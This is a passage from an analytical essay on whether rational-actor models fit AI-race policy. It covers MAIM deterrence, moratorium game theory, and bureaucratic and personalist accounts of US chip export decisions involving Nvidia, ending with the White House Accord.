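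Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several of these critics in September 2025. One criticism is that states lack the foresight for MAIM. They answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that many American analysts already understand what is at stake in AI. They assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert. Another criticism is that MAIM lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including rationality. They answer that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though those conditions often held imperfectly. They also argue that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it does not need a surviving force that can retaliate. They add that red lines need not be exact, and that under most projections rivals would have months or years to respond once AI systems start doing AI research on their own.

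Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a rival determined to race at any cost. They argue that gradual sabotage would still slow such a rival, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions, and other states could then decide what to do next. This is their best answer to the critics of rational-actor models, because it gives MAIM some value even when deterrence fails. But those states would then be in an escalating conflict with a leader who has already ignored several warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would go that far if it expected such a response, but this assumes the rationality that the critics question.

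The answer about foresight is convincing for agencies but less so for heads of government. An officer who prepares a cyberattack does not decide whether to launch it, and an analyst who understands the stakes may be unable to persuade a president who has stopped listening.

Delaney quantified the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, which appeared after the reply. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that, if so, China will delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down if both of those happen. The chance of all three is about 25%. Delaney acknowledges treating both countries as unified actors, and considers this more accurate for China than for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions.

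The 60% for Chinese attacks partly reflects Delaney's view that the strategic case for attacking is strong but that leaders and institutions may find it hard to begin. Replacing that 60% with certainty would raise the total only to 42%, so most of Delaney's doubt about MAIM would remain even if China's leaders followed their interests exactly.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that a moratorium among self-interested states need not fail. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race. A state that pauses and still wins builds its AI safely, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. The paper lists hostility among the factors that raise *W*, so this model can also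 represent enmity.

The paper also includes the same enmity as Armstrong and colleagues, in different units. If the payoffs are rescaled so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win 1, their *e* equals *W*/(1 + *C*). A state with *W* = 1 and *C* = 4 has an *e* of 0.2. More fear of a catastrophe (a higher *C*) therefore lowers *e*, as does less hatred of the rival (a lower *W*), and a surge of hatred can cancel out a growing fear. Because the paper keeps *W* at 1 or below, it too excludes a state that would prefer a catastrophe to its rival's victory.

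Suppose the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better once *C* is above roughly 1.6. If the rival is racing, a paused state wins 18% of the time, and pausing is better only once *C* is above roughly 8.9.

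Both states race when *C* is below 1.6 and pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If *C* is 5, a state does better to pause as long as the chance that its rival races is below about 80%. When one state is well ahead, the model can also produce a result in which the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races to catch up. Root likewise finds that adding cumulative dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

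The moratorium paper lists among its limitations that it treats nations as rational actors, although policy comes from many people playing "nested games" within each country. A president facing an election may want quick results that conflict with the nation's long-term interest. The paper also uses a single objective value for *C*, while leaders act on their own beliefs about it, which may differ.

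That omission affects the paper's most hopeful claim, that perceptions of the danger have been rising since 2023. As evidence, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls, an executive order by President Biden and new AI safety institutes, including the American one that Lutnick's department renamed in June 2025. The government's apparent estimate of *C* had changed with the people in charge, but the public was still worried. In polling that October by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

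### What a reckless rival does to a pause

A game theorist can represent an unpredictable leader without giving up rational choice. The standard tool is the type, the kind of player one may be facing, which one knows only as a probability. Suppose a government is considering a pause, and its payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 4 |

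With probability *q*, the rival is a type that races regardless. Otherwise it pauses. Pausing is worth 10(1 − *q*) to the government, and racing is worth 7(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Pausing is therefore better when 3(1 − *q*) > 4*q*, which means *q* is below 3/7, about 43%.

This result holds whether the rival's leader is greedy, fanatical, furious about an insult or badly informed, because the government needs only *q*. The leader's motive does affect how an analyst would estimate *q* and what might reduce it. A side payment could win over a greedy leader but would do little for one who wanted revenge.

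Now suppose that racing against a paused rival is worth 9 instead of 7, perhaps because the technology has become more valuable, and the other payoffs stay the same. Pausing is better when

10(1 − *q*) > 9(1 − *q*) + 4*q*

which simplifies to 1 − *q* > 4*q*, so *q* must be below 1/5. A government that puts *q* at 30% would have paused under the original payoffs, with an expected 7 against 6.1. Under the new ones it races, with 7.5 against 7. Its opinion of the rival has not changed, and it still likes a mutual pause best.

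The possibility that a leader is reckless can also lead prudent leaders to race. In an example with the original payoffs, there is a 20% chance that the rival's leader is reckless. A prudent leader would pause only if they trusted the other government, and there is a 40% chance that they do not. The total chance that the rival races is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, which is above the threshold. Two prudent governments could race because each suspected that the other was reckless, or that the other suspected it of being reckless.

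These games are played once, but a moratorium might have to last for many years. If there is a 5% chance each year that some leader breaks it on impulse, the chance that this happens within ten years is about 40%. A model with a single decision could easily miss this risk because it looks small in any one year.

The critique therefore matters most when a realistic view of the rival's leader would move *q* across the threshold. With the payoffs of *The Manhattan Trap*, the threshold is 8/9, so a government could accept nearly everything the critics say about its rival and still hold back. Replacing the 7 in the table with 11 would produce a prisoner's dilemma, where the critique makes no difference to the choice either, because racing is better at every value of *q*. In games between these two cases, an analyst who assumes that the rival is prudent can recommend a pause that a better-informed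 analyst would reject.

In those middle cases, the critique can also change which remedies look best. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the paused government to recover some lost ground, so that it gets 3 instead of 0. If the other payoffs stay the same, pausing is better when 10(1 − *q*) + 3*q* > 7(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, or when *q* is below 3/4. Such inspections would help even if they didn't change the rival's character or intentions. The critique applies more strongly to MAIM, because its threat has to influence the leader it is aimed at, and a single leader who ignores the threat could start a war.

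## Government as bureaucracies and bargaining officials

Models of the AI race give each country a single set of preferences, but departments of the same government can act on different preferences. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of 75,000 advanced AI chips to the Chinese company Alibaba. In February the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies and then withdrew the listing, before restoring it in June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). The officials involved need not have been impulsive or dishonest, because the two departments have different duties and deal with different people.

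The bureaucratic model explains policy as the result of agencies' routines and bargaining among officials with different interests. Its best-known version comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) explains the crisis three times, each time with a different idea of what a government is.

### Three accounts of the missile crisis

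On October 16, 1962, President John Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. After six days of secret discussion he announced a naval blockade, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

Allison's first model treats the state as a rational, unitary actor and explains why Kennedy chose a blockade. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, while an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have missed some missiles. A blockade showed resolve where the American navy was strongest and left the next move to Khrushchev.

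Records that came out decades later show that the Americans made this calculation with wrong numbers. About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate, and Washington did not know that they had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. The records also undermined the usual explanation that Khrushchev gave way because superior force left him no choice. Kennedy had also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

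In the second model, a government is a collection of large organizations. Each follows its own standard procedures, and leaders mostly choose among things the organizations already know how to do. Allison used this model to explain why the Soviets concealed the shipment of the missiles with great care but then built the launch sites in the open, in a layout that American analysts recognized from photographs of the Soviet Union. He argued that different organizations handled shipping and construction, and that the construction crews worked as they did at home, where they had never had to hide a site.

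Soviet sources have since complicated this answer. Before the operation, senior officers visited Cuba and told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. So the leadership had thought about concealment, which failed partly because Khrushchev received bad advice.

The third model is about individual officials, who bargain from their posts. Allison uses it to explain why Kennedy moved from favoring an air strike to ordering a blockade during the first week. In Allison's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA wanted a strike, but Kennedy trusted other advisers more. His brother Robert and the Defense secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed a strike, and the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. The blockade resulted from this contest, and with different advisers Kennedy might have ordered a strike.

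Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, and the tapes show advisers changing their minds within days, which fixed departmental interests don't easily explain. By October 27 Kennedy was more willing than most of them to give up the missiles in Turkey. Allison had repeated a story that Kennedy ordered those missiles removed well before the crisis and that officials ignored him. Historians have found no such order, though Kennedy did ask in August 1962 what could be done to remove them.

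In 1999, Allison and Zelikow published a revised edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of the paper, which took account of the new evidence and kept all three models. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that the revised edition does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

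### The critics

Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) objected that the president chooses the bargainers. A president appoints the heads of departments, decides who attends the important meetings, and can ignore or dismiss anyone. The group Kennedy picked to advise him on Cuba included his brother, who as attorney general had no formal responsibility for foreign policy. Krasner argued that agencies make policy on their own mainly where the president is not paying attention, and that a president's attention depends on his or her values. He also worried that the bureaucratic model excuses leaders, since voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a decision that no one person made.

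Another complaint is that the models are too loose to test. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined their internal logic and concluded that all three needed substantial reformulation. The rational model leaves out much of the strategic interaction that game theorists study. The organizational model assumes that simple routines produce crude behavior, but an organization can combine many of them to do something too complicated for any one person. The bargaining model includes so many influences, from an official's skill and personality to the rules of the meeting, that an analyst can nearly always find one that fits the outcome.

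The political scientist David Welch, also writing in 1992, challenged the idea that officials' posts predict their positions, which its supporters sum up as "where you stand depends on where you sit". McNamara ran the Pentagon but argued that the missiles in Cuba hardly changed the military balance. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon favored an air strike, though his department had little at stake.

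A more modest version of the bureaucratic model survives these objections. Organizations affect what leaders know and which options are ready to use, and they work out the details of leaders' decisions. An official's post is a better guide to what that official can delay or block than to what he or she believes. If Krasner is right, agency routine should dominate while the president is uninterested in a subject and give way once the president takes it up.

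Rational officials may each pursue a sensible goal while the government as a whole contradicts itself, so the bureaucratic model undermines the assumption that government is a single actor more than the assumption of rationality. The model also leaves room for personal rivalry, since two officials who hate each other may fail to reach a bargain that would suit both their departments.

### Chip controls before the president took an interest

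American controls on AI chips, which are separate from the June 2026 export controls on AI models, are a good test. They have lasted through two administrations, and Congress recently obtained sworn testimony about how officials made the decisions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues licenses. The Defense, State and Energy departments review applications. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes to a committee chaired by a Commerce official. The chair's decision stands unless another department appeals to a higher level. A department that objects to a sale Commerce favors therefore has to keep contesting it to stop it.

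In October 2022, under President Joe Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on computing performance and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, and it later offered a similar version of the H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on computing performance relative to chip size, which covered both new products. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

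Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits to enable Chinese AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not restrict the H20 chip until April 2025. Allison's organizational model explains this delay well. An agency needs limits it can measure and enforce, a company can design a product to fit them, and the agency then takes about a year to write new ones. Raimondo's warning suggests that the Biden administration did not hold off in order to leave China some access.

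The next change followed an election. A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, partly to keep China from getting computing power through those countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Its officials said the rule would burden American companies and insult friendly countries by treating them as second-class.

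The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, nothing replaced its limits on foreign data centers. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, chiefly Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rentals supply 24% of China's AI computing power. The new president's views explain the decision to drop the rule, but the 18 months without a substitute look more like the result of slow agency work on a problem that did not interest him.

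### What Huang's access changed

Trump did take an interest in Nvidia's direct sales. In April 2025 his administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The administration reversed the decision in July, days after Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25%.

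Huang described the negotiation to two House committees under oath on December 1, 2026. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump began at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang accepted when Trump settled on 25%. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, so the difference between 50% and 25% comes to $600 million on those sales alone.

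In an ordinary agency process, lawyers would have considered the law before anyone named a percentage. Here, the president agreed the price first, and officials then had to find a legal way to collect it. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned that the company could not lawfully just hand over profits, so the administration decided to collect the money as a 25% tariff. This account comes from Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) explains that the arrangement requires the chips to pass through US territory on their way to China.

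Huang has access to the administration that few company heads have. He named Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as his main contacts there, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*. He said he spoke with the president a handful of times in a year, usually by phone, and generally went somewhere he could talk alone. Nvidia also gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a month before the H200 decision. WKNO's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that Huang testified the donation and the decision were unrelated, and nothing in the released testimony proves an exchange.

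The testimony is strong evidence that Huang affected the price, but weaker evidence that he persuaded Trump to allow the sales. Trump may already have decided to allow them when he asked for half the proceeds. Huang said Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". Either way, the decision fits Krasner's account better than Allison's, because Trump dealt with the company himself once he cared about the subject.

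### What the agencies still decided

Trump's announcement did not specify who could buy the chips, how many, or on what conditions. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming denial, and required proof that American customers had enough supply, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Officials from several departments then drafted the license conditions.

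Here Nvidia used its access to the president to bargain. On a call that January, Teter told more than a dozen officials that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and said, "He wants this to go fast." Semafor reported the call, and Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) reproduces much of Semafor's account. The officials wanted Nvidia to identify the customers of cloud companies before shipping, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia called the first demand a deal-killer and wanted vetting to start at tens of thousands of chips.

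The Commerce Department also gave Nvidia a draft of the conditions, and Nvidia passed back edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes the exchange but says it is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants and that the final conditions protected national security.

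Some officials resisted, or at least kept to their usual rules. According to a report in The Information, summarized in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over the objections of other agencies. In a separate case, Kessler let Teter contact Commerce agents who were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China. Khaleej Times reports that the agents told Teter it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to give Nvidia information.

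Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 879,000, or 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Business Today adds that Alibaba received 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought, while Tencent received all 150,000. Alibaba would probably have got more if officials had only been carrying out the president's wish to sell, and Tencent would have got fewer if they had been following the Pentagon's list, which had included it since January 2025. The pattern looks like a compromise, although the figures do not show which department asked for which cut.

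Approval also did not mean delivery. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Beijing had been discouraging its companies from buying, which an analyst who knew only the American side might have mistaken for bureaucratic delay in Washington. In August, Beijing allowed the first deliveries under import licenses that it granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

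### Did the sales serve a national strategy?

A defender of the rational-actor model could reply that these officials were arguing over details, and that the United States had a good reason to sell chips to China. Huang argues that American chips keep China dependent on American technology, while a complete ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports this argument and says some members of the administration share it. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and he tied the return of the H20 to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The administration also kept Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market, as this strategy would require, and the H200 was about 18 months behind them when sales opened.

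Critics in Congress answer that the chips could strengthen China's armed forces, and Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) contrasts this fear with the industry's argument. Both sides could be reasoning well about the same national interest. They disagree about how quickly China could build good chips of its own and how much damage it could do with American ones in the meantime.

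Beijing's behavior suggests that its leaders take the danger of dependence seriously, though Engadget reports that they also feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. It also shows that the strategy is weak against a rival that understands it and can decline to buy. The 25% charge is harder to explain as part of that strategy. If the U.S. government wanted to make China as dependent as possible, it would want the chips to be cheap, but a charge on each sale either raises the price or gives Nvidia less reason to sell. A wish for revenue, or for a visible share of the deal, explains the charge more easily.

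BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, is even harder to reconcile with a strategy of dependence. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H200s. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a license too. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is more dependent on the United States than one that owns them, because Washington can cut off the service.

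A consistent strategist could sell the H200 and block rentals of anything newer, because foreign data centers offer better chips than China can buy directly. That policy is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the government waited 18 months to block the rentals. The bureaucratic explanation is that supporters of sales and supporters of restrictions won different decisions.

Huang's access cannot explain the November rule either, because the rule hurts Nvidia's customers. He resigned on November 12 after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she was a spy, and China denies that she is one. BIS released the rule four days later. The scandal may have sped up its release, but a regulation this detailed was probably being prepared well before then.

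A week later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, though it had rejected his offer to return only days earlier. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed for his return, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Trump said he did so because the country has to protect its most brilliant people. Within eight days, the administration had tightened the controls on Nvidia's chips and intervened to restore the most prominent critic of strict controls.

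As of December 5, 2026, Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, including those that Washington had approved, and its most advanced chips remain off limits to Chinese buyers. Companies that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers have until February to get a license or stop serving them. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that the Republican chairs of the two House committees that questioned Huang want Congress to pass an export-control law before the end of the year. Such a law could limit what a president can trade away in a phone call. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

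## Personalist rule: when decisions follow one leader

Personalist rule is government in which one leader controls appointments and policy with little check from party, army, courts or legislature. Trump and Huang settled on 25% before officials had worked out how to collect it lawfully, and a personalist leader can make most important decisions that way.

Many models that treat a state as one person also assume that the state judges its interests correctly. Under personalist rule, that depends on the leader's judgment and on what others dare to tell the leader, so these models may suit such a country less well than they seem to.

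### Measuring personalism

Geddes, Wright and Frantz built the best-known measure of personalist rule for their book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). They recorded eight signs of personal control for each dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010. Four of the signs concern armed force: whether the leader personally controls the security services, sets up loyal paramilitary units, decides army promotions, and purges officers without trial. The other four are whether the leader controls appointments to high office, created a new party for support, picks the ruling party's executive committee, and can count on that committee to approve anything.

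A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. It treats each sign as imperfect evidence of an underlying degree of personalism, *θ*:

P(sign is present) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the level of personalism at which a leader has a 50% chance of showing the sign, and *a* is how sharply the sign separates leaders above that level from those below it. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a leader at *θ* = 0 has a 12% chance of showing the sign and a leader at *θ* = 2 has an 88% chance. A sign that nearly every dictator shows has a low *b* and does little to identify the most personalist ones.

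In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright separates personalism from party dominance and military rule and finds that all three are largely unrelated to the usual scales from democracy to autocracy. A harsh dictatorship may therefore have a leader whom colleagues can overrule.

The scores depend on what outsiders can learn. A committee that always votes with the leader may be powerless, or its members may have debated the decision beforehand. Coders might also infer that a leader has unchecked power because the leader did something reckless. Using the score to explain the recklessness would then be circular.

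### Which dictators start disputes

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, sorted dictatorships by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether those insiders are civilians or officers:

| | Civilian insiders | Military insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Can punish the leader** | Machine (the Soviet Union after Stalin) | Junta (Argentina in 1982) |
| **Cannot** | Boss (Saddam Hussein's Iraq) | Strongman (Idi Amin's Uganda) |

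Weeks examined whether one country in a pair started a militarized dispute with the other in a given year, using data from 1946 to 1999. Such disputes include threats and displays of force, so most are not wars. Juntas, bosses and strongmen started disputes more often than machines did, while machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies. The usual contrast between peaceful democracies and aggressive dictatorships therefore leaves out a large difference among dictatorships.

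Small yearly risks add up, as they do over a long moratorium. A government with five hostile neighbors and a 1% chance each year of starting a dispute with each one has about a 40% chance of starting at least one dispute within ten years. If the yearly chance is 2% for each neighbor, the ten-year chance is about 64%.

Weeks argues that personalist leaders fight more because nobody can reliably restrain or remove them, and because the people who reach such positions tend to be unusually willing to use force. Some cases fit the first reason. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years after the missile crisis, with Cuba among their grievances, and Argentina's generals forced out Leopoldo Galtieri within days of losing the Falklands War. Saddam, however, ruled for another twelve years after losing the Gulf War in 1991.

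The second reason makes the finding harder to interpret. If ruthless people both destroy checks on their power and start disputes, the missing checks may not be what causes the disputes. Causation could also run the other way, because a country under threat may hand more power to one leader. Military rule tends to arise in states whose territory is threatened, which might account for much of the juntas' record.

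Weeks extended the argument in a later book, and reviewers raised further objections in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. Alex Weisiger pointed out that the Persian Gulf monarchies do not fit the four types easily, and that Communist ideology might explain some of the results. Hein Goemans objected that the theory considers only the country that starts a dispute, although a leader's choice also depends on how they expect the opponent to act. Goemans also offered a different explanation of the Falklands War. Alexander Downes thought the categories paid too little attention to relations between civilians and soldiers, which differed greatly among Imperial Japan, Wilhelmine Germany and Nasser's Egypt.

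These objections weaken the claim that personalism by itself makes a country start disputes. They matter less for predicting how a given government will behave, since a correlation can improve a forecast even if its cause is unclear.

### Loyalists and bad news

Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that capable ministers are more dangerous to a ruler because they are better at judging whether a plot would succeed. It can therefore be rational for a personalist leader who fears a coup to promote loyal but incompetent people, even though this damages the country.

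Officials who serve under one dominant leader have little reason to report failure. In 1959, Mao Zedong purged China's defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticizing the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming. Other officials kept exaggerating their harvests, the state took grain based on those figures, and the famine grew worse.

The effect compounds as reports pass upward. Suppose a warning has to get past four officials. If each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the leader 41% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it reaches the leader only 6% of the time. A leader who thought a plan had an even chance of being flawed, and then heard no warning, could reasonably lower that chance to 37% in the first case but only to 48% in the second.

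A rational leader would know this and treat silence as nearly worthless. The damage is greater when the leader takes it for agreement.

### Four biases

McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that personalist leaders are especially likely to make that kind of mistake. The article is about nuclear deterrence, but it also covers AI and other new weapons, which leave leaders less time to think.

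McDermott discusses four biases. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. In war games, players who overrated their chances were more likely to attack. The planning fallacy is underestimating how long one's own plans will take and how much they will cost. McDermott applies both to Vladimir Putin, who expected to defeat Ukraine within days.

The illusion of validity is excessive trust in a prediction because it fits a coherent story. In one experiment, people rated a nuclear war following a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which cannot be right because the second includes the first. McDermott sees something similar in Trump's remark in late 2025 that Chinese military drills around Taiwan did not worry him because he had a great relationship with Xi.

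The prominence effect arises when people must justify a choice. They give most weight to the value that is easiest to defend, which in foreign policy is usually national security, and neglect other values. Leaders can then accept enormous harm to foreigners, or overlook the damage that retaliation would do to their own country.

Everyone has these biases, but McDermott thinks personalist leaders are more exposed to them because they do not have to persuade a wide coalition, which would force them to think more slowly. They also choose advisers for loyalty, and they rose to power by trusting their instincts and continue to do so.

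The evidence for this argument is uneven. The four biases rest mainly on experiments with ordinary people. McDermott also cites a study of overconfidence among about 2,000 people working in national security, and Weeks's statistics on military disputes under different regimes. But those statistics record what governments did, not how biased their leaders were. McDermott cites no study that measures any of the four biases in personalist leaders and compares them with leaders who face stronger checks. The link between the biases and personalist rule is a plausible inference, supported by examples such as Putin's, but a researcher who looked only for examples of failure would also find plenty among elected leaders.

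McDermott gives the example of President Jimmy Carter's 1980 plan to rescue American hostages in Iran. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, kept objecting, and Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance was away.

McDermott recommends that leaders consider other explanations, ask why they might be wrong, appoint a devil's advocate, break plans into parts and compare their predictions with results. McDermott also recommends that governments agree on checklists before a crisis. These would make a leader answer certain questions before launching nuclear weapons, such as which values matter most, without prescribing what to do. McDermott's evidence that checklists save lives comes from hospitals, where staff have supervisors. McDermott concedes that the leaders who most need such procedures are the least likely to adopt them, but suggests they might accept a procedure more readily if it seemed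 to support their own decisions and did not give power to anyone else.

### Can an elected government be personalist?

Trump faces checks that Saddam did not. The Senate confirms his senior appointees, states pass their own laws, and the Constitution bars him from winning a third election. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used for his broadest tariffs did not authorize them.

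Political scientists nevertheless find degrees of personalism in democracies. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, built a yearly index of it for the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. *How personalist politics is changing democracies*, which uses an index of this kind, reports that personalism has risen and is associated with populism and a higher chance of democratic erosion. This is again a correlation, and voters' loss of faith in parties might be causing all three.

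In *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021) use a related measure for parties, rating a party as more personalist the more it serves the leader's career and the more control the leader has over it than other senior figures do. Trump did not found the Republican Party, but he has strong control over it because he can back challengers to Republicans who defy him.

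Asking how personalist a government is in each policy area is more useful than giving it a single label. For example, Congress has left presidents wide discretion over export licenses, and courts are reluctant to second-guess them on national security. A president who faces strong checks on taxation may therefore face few when deciding which chips companies can sell to China. Much of AI policy falls in areas where presidents face few checks, so the personalist model could fit AI policy better than it fits American government as a whole.

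### Neo-royalism

In *Further Back to the Future*, Goddard and Newman (2025) argue that Trump is promoting an international order they call neo-royalism, in which the main actors are cliques instead of states. A clique is a small, exclusive network around a leader who claims unrestricted authority. They say Trump's clique includes his children, loyal officials and several technology investors, and that it aims to keep itself above everyone else in wealth and status by extracting payments and displays of deference.

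Goddard and Newman use this to explain conduct that looks odd for a state seeking power. The United States threatened allies such as Canada and Denmark while seeking deals with Russia and China. It raised tariffs and then granted exceptions, so that companies and governments had to bargain. Vietnam's government reportedly bypassed its usual permits for a $1.5 billion Trump development, and Qatar offered a luxury jet for the president's use. Goddard and Newman also cite Nvidia's agreement to pay the U.S. government 15% of its Chinese revenue as an example.

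This theory supports critics of rational-actor models less than it may seem to. It rejects the idea that the state is the actor, but the cliques it describes pursue wealth and status rationally. Goddard and Newman warn against dismissing the pattern as a quirk of Trump's personality. If they are right, an analyst should replace the national interest with the clique's interest and still assume rational choice.

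Some scholars, whom Goddard and Newman cite, explain the same events differently, seeing Trump as a nationalist who treats every relationship as a transaction. His complaints about allies also predate any clique. In 1987 he paid for full-page newspaper advertisements accusing them of taking advantage of American protection. The Nvidia payments went to the government and not to his family, although Goddard and Newman could answer that the payments still made the company more dependent on him. But if money for the family, money for the Treasury and arbitrary threats all count as signs of neo-royalism, few policies could count against the theory.

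The record is also more mixed than the theory implies. According to Brookings' *Whose rules*, the administration's withdrawals from international institutions have been far less sweeping than people expected. Goddard and Newman themselves present neo-royalism as an ideal type and one contender among several, and they do not predict that it will win. They add that Xi fits it only partly. He has concentrated power in himself, but he bases his authority on fighting corruption and presents China as a defender of international rules.

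### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for Xi the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that they discussed concerns about regulating AI.

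Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the companies could take to their next meeting with Trump, and circulated a draft before the lunch where they signed. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, adds that five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

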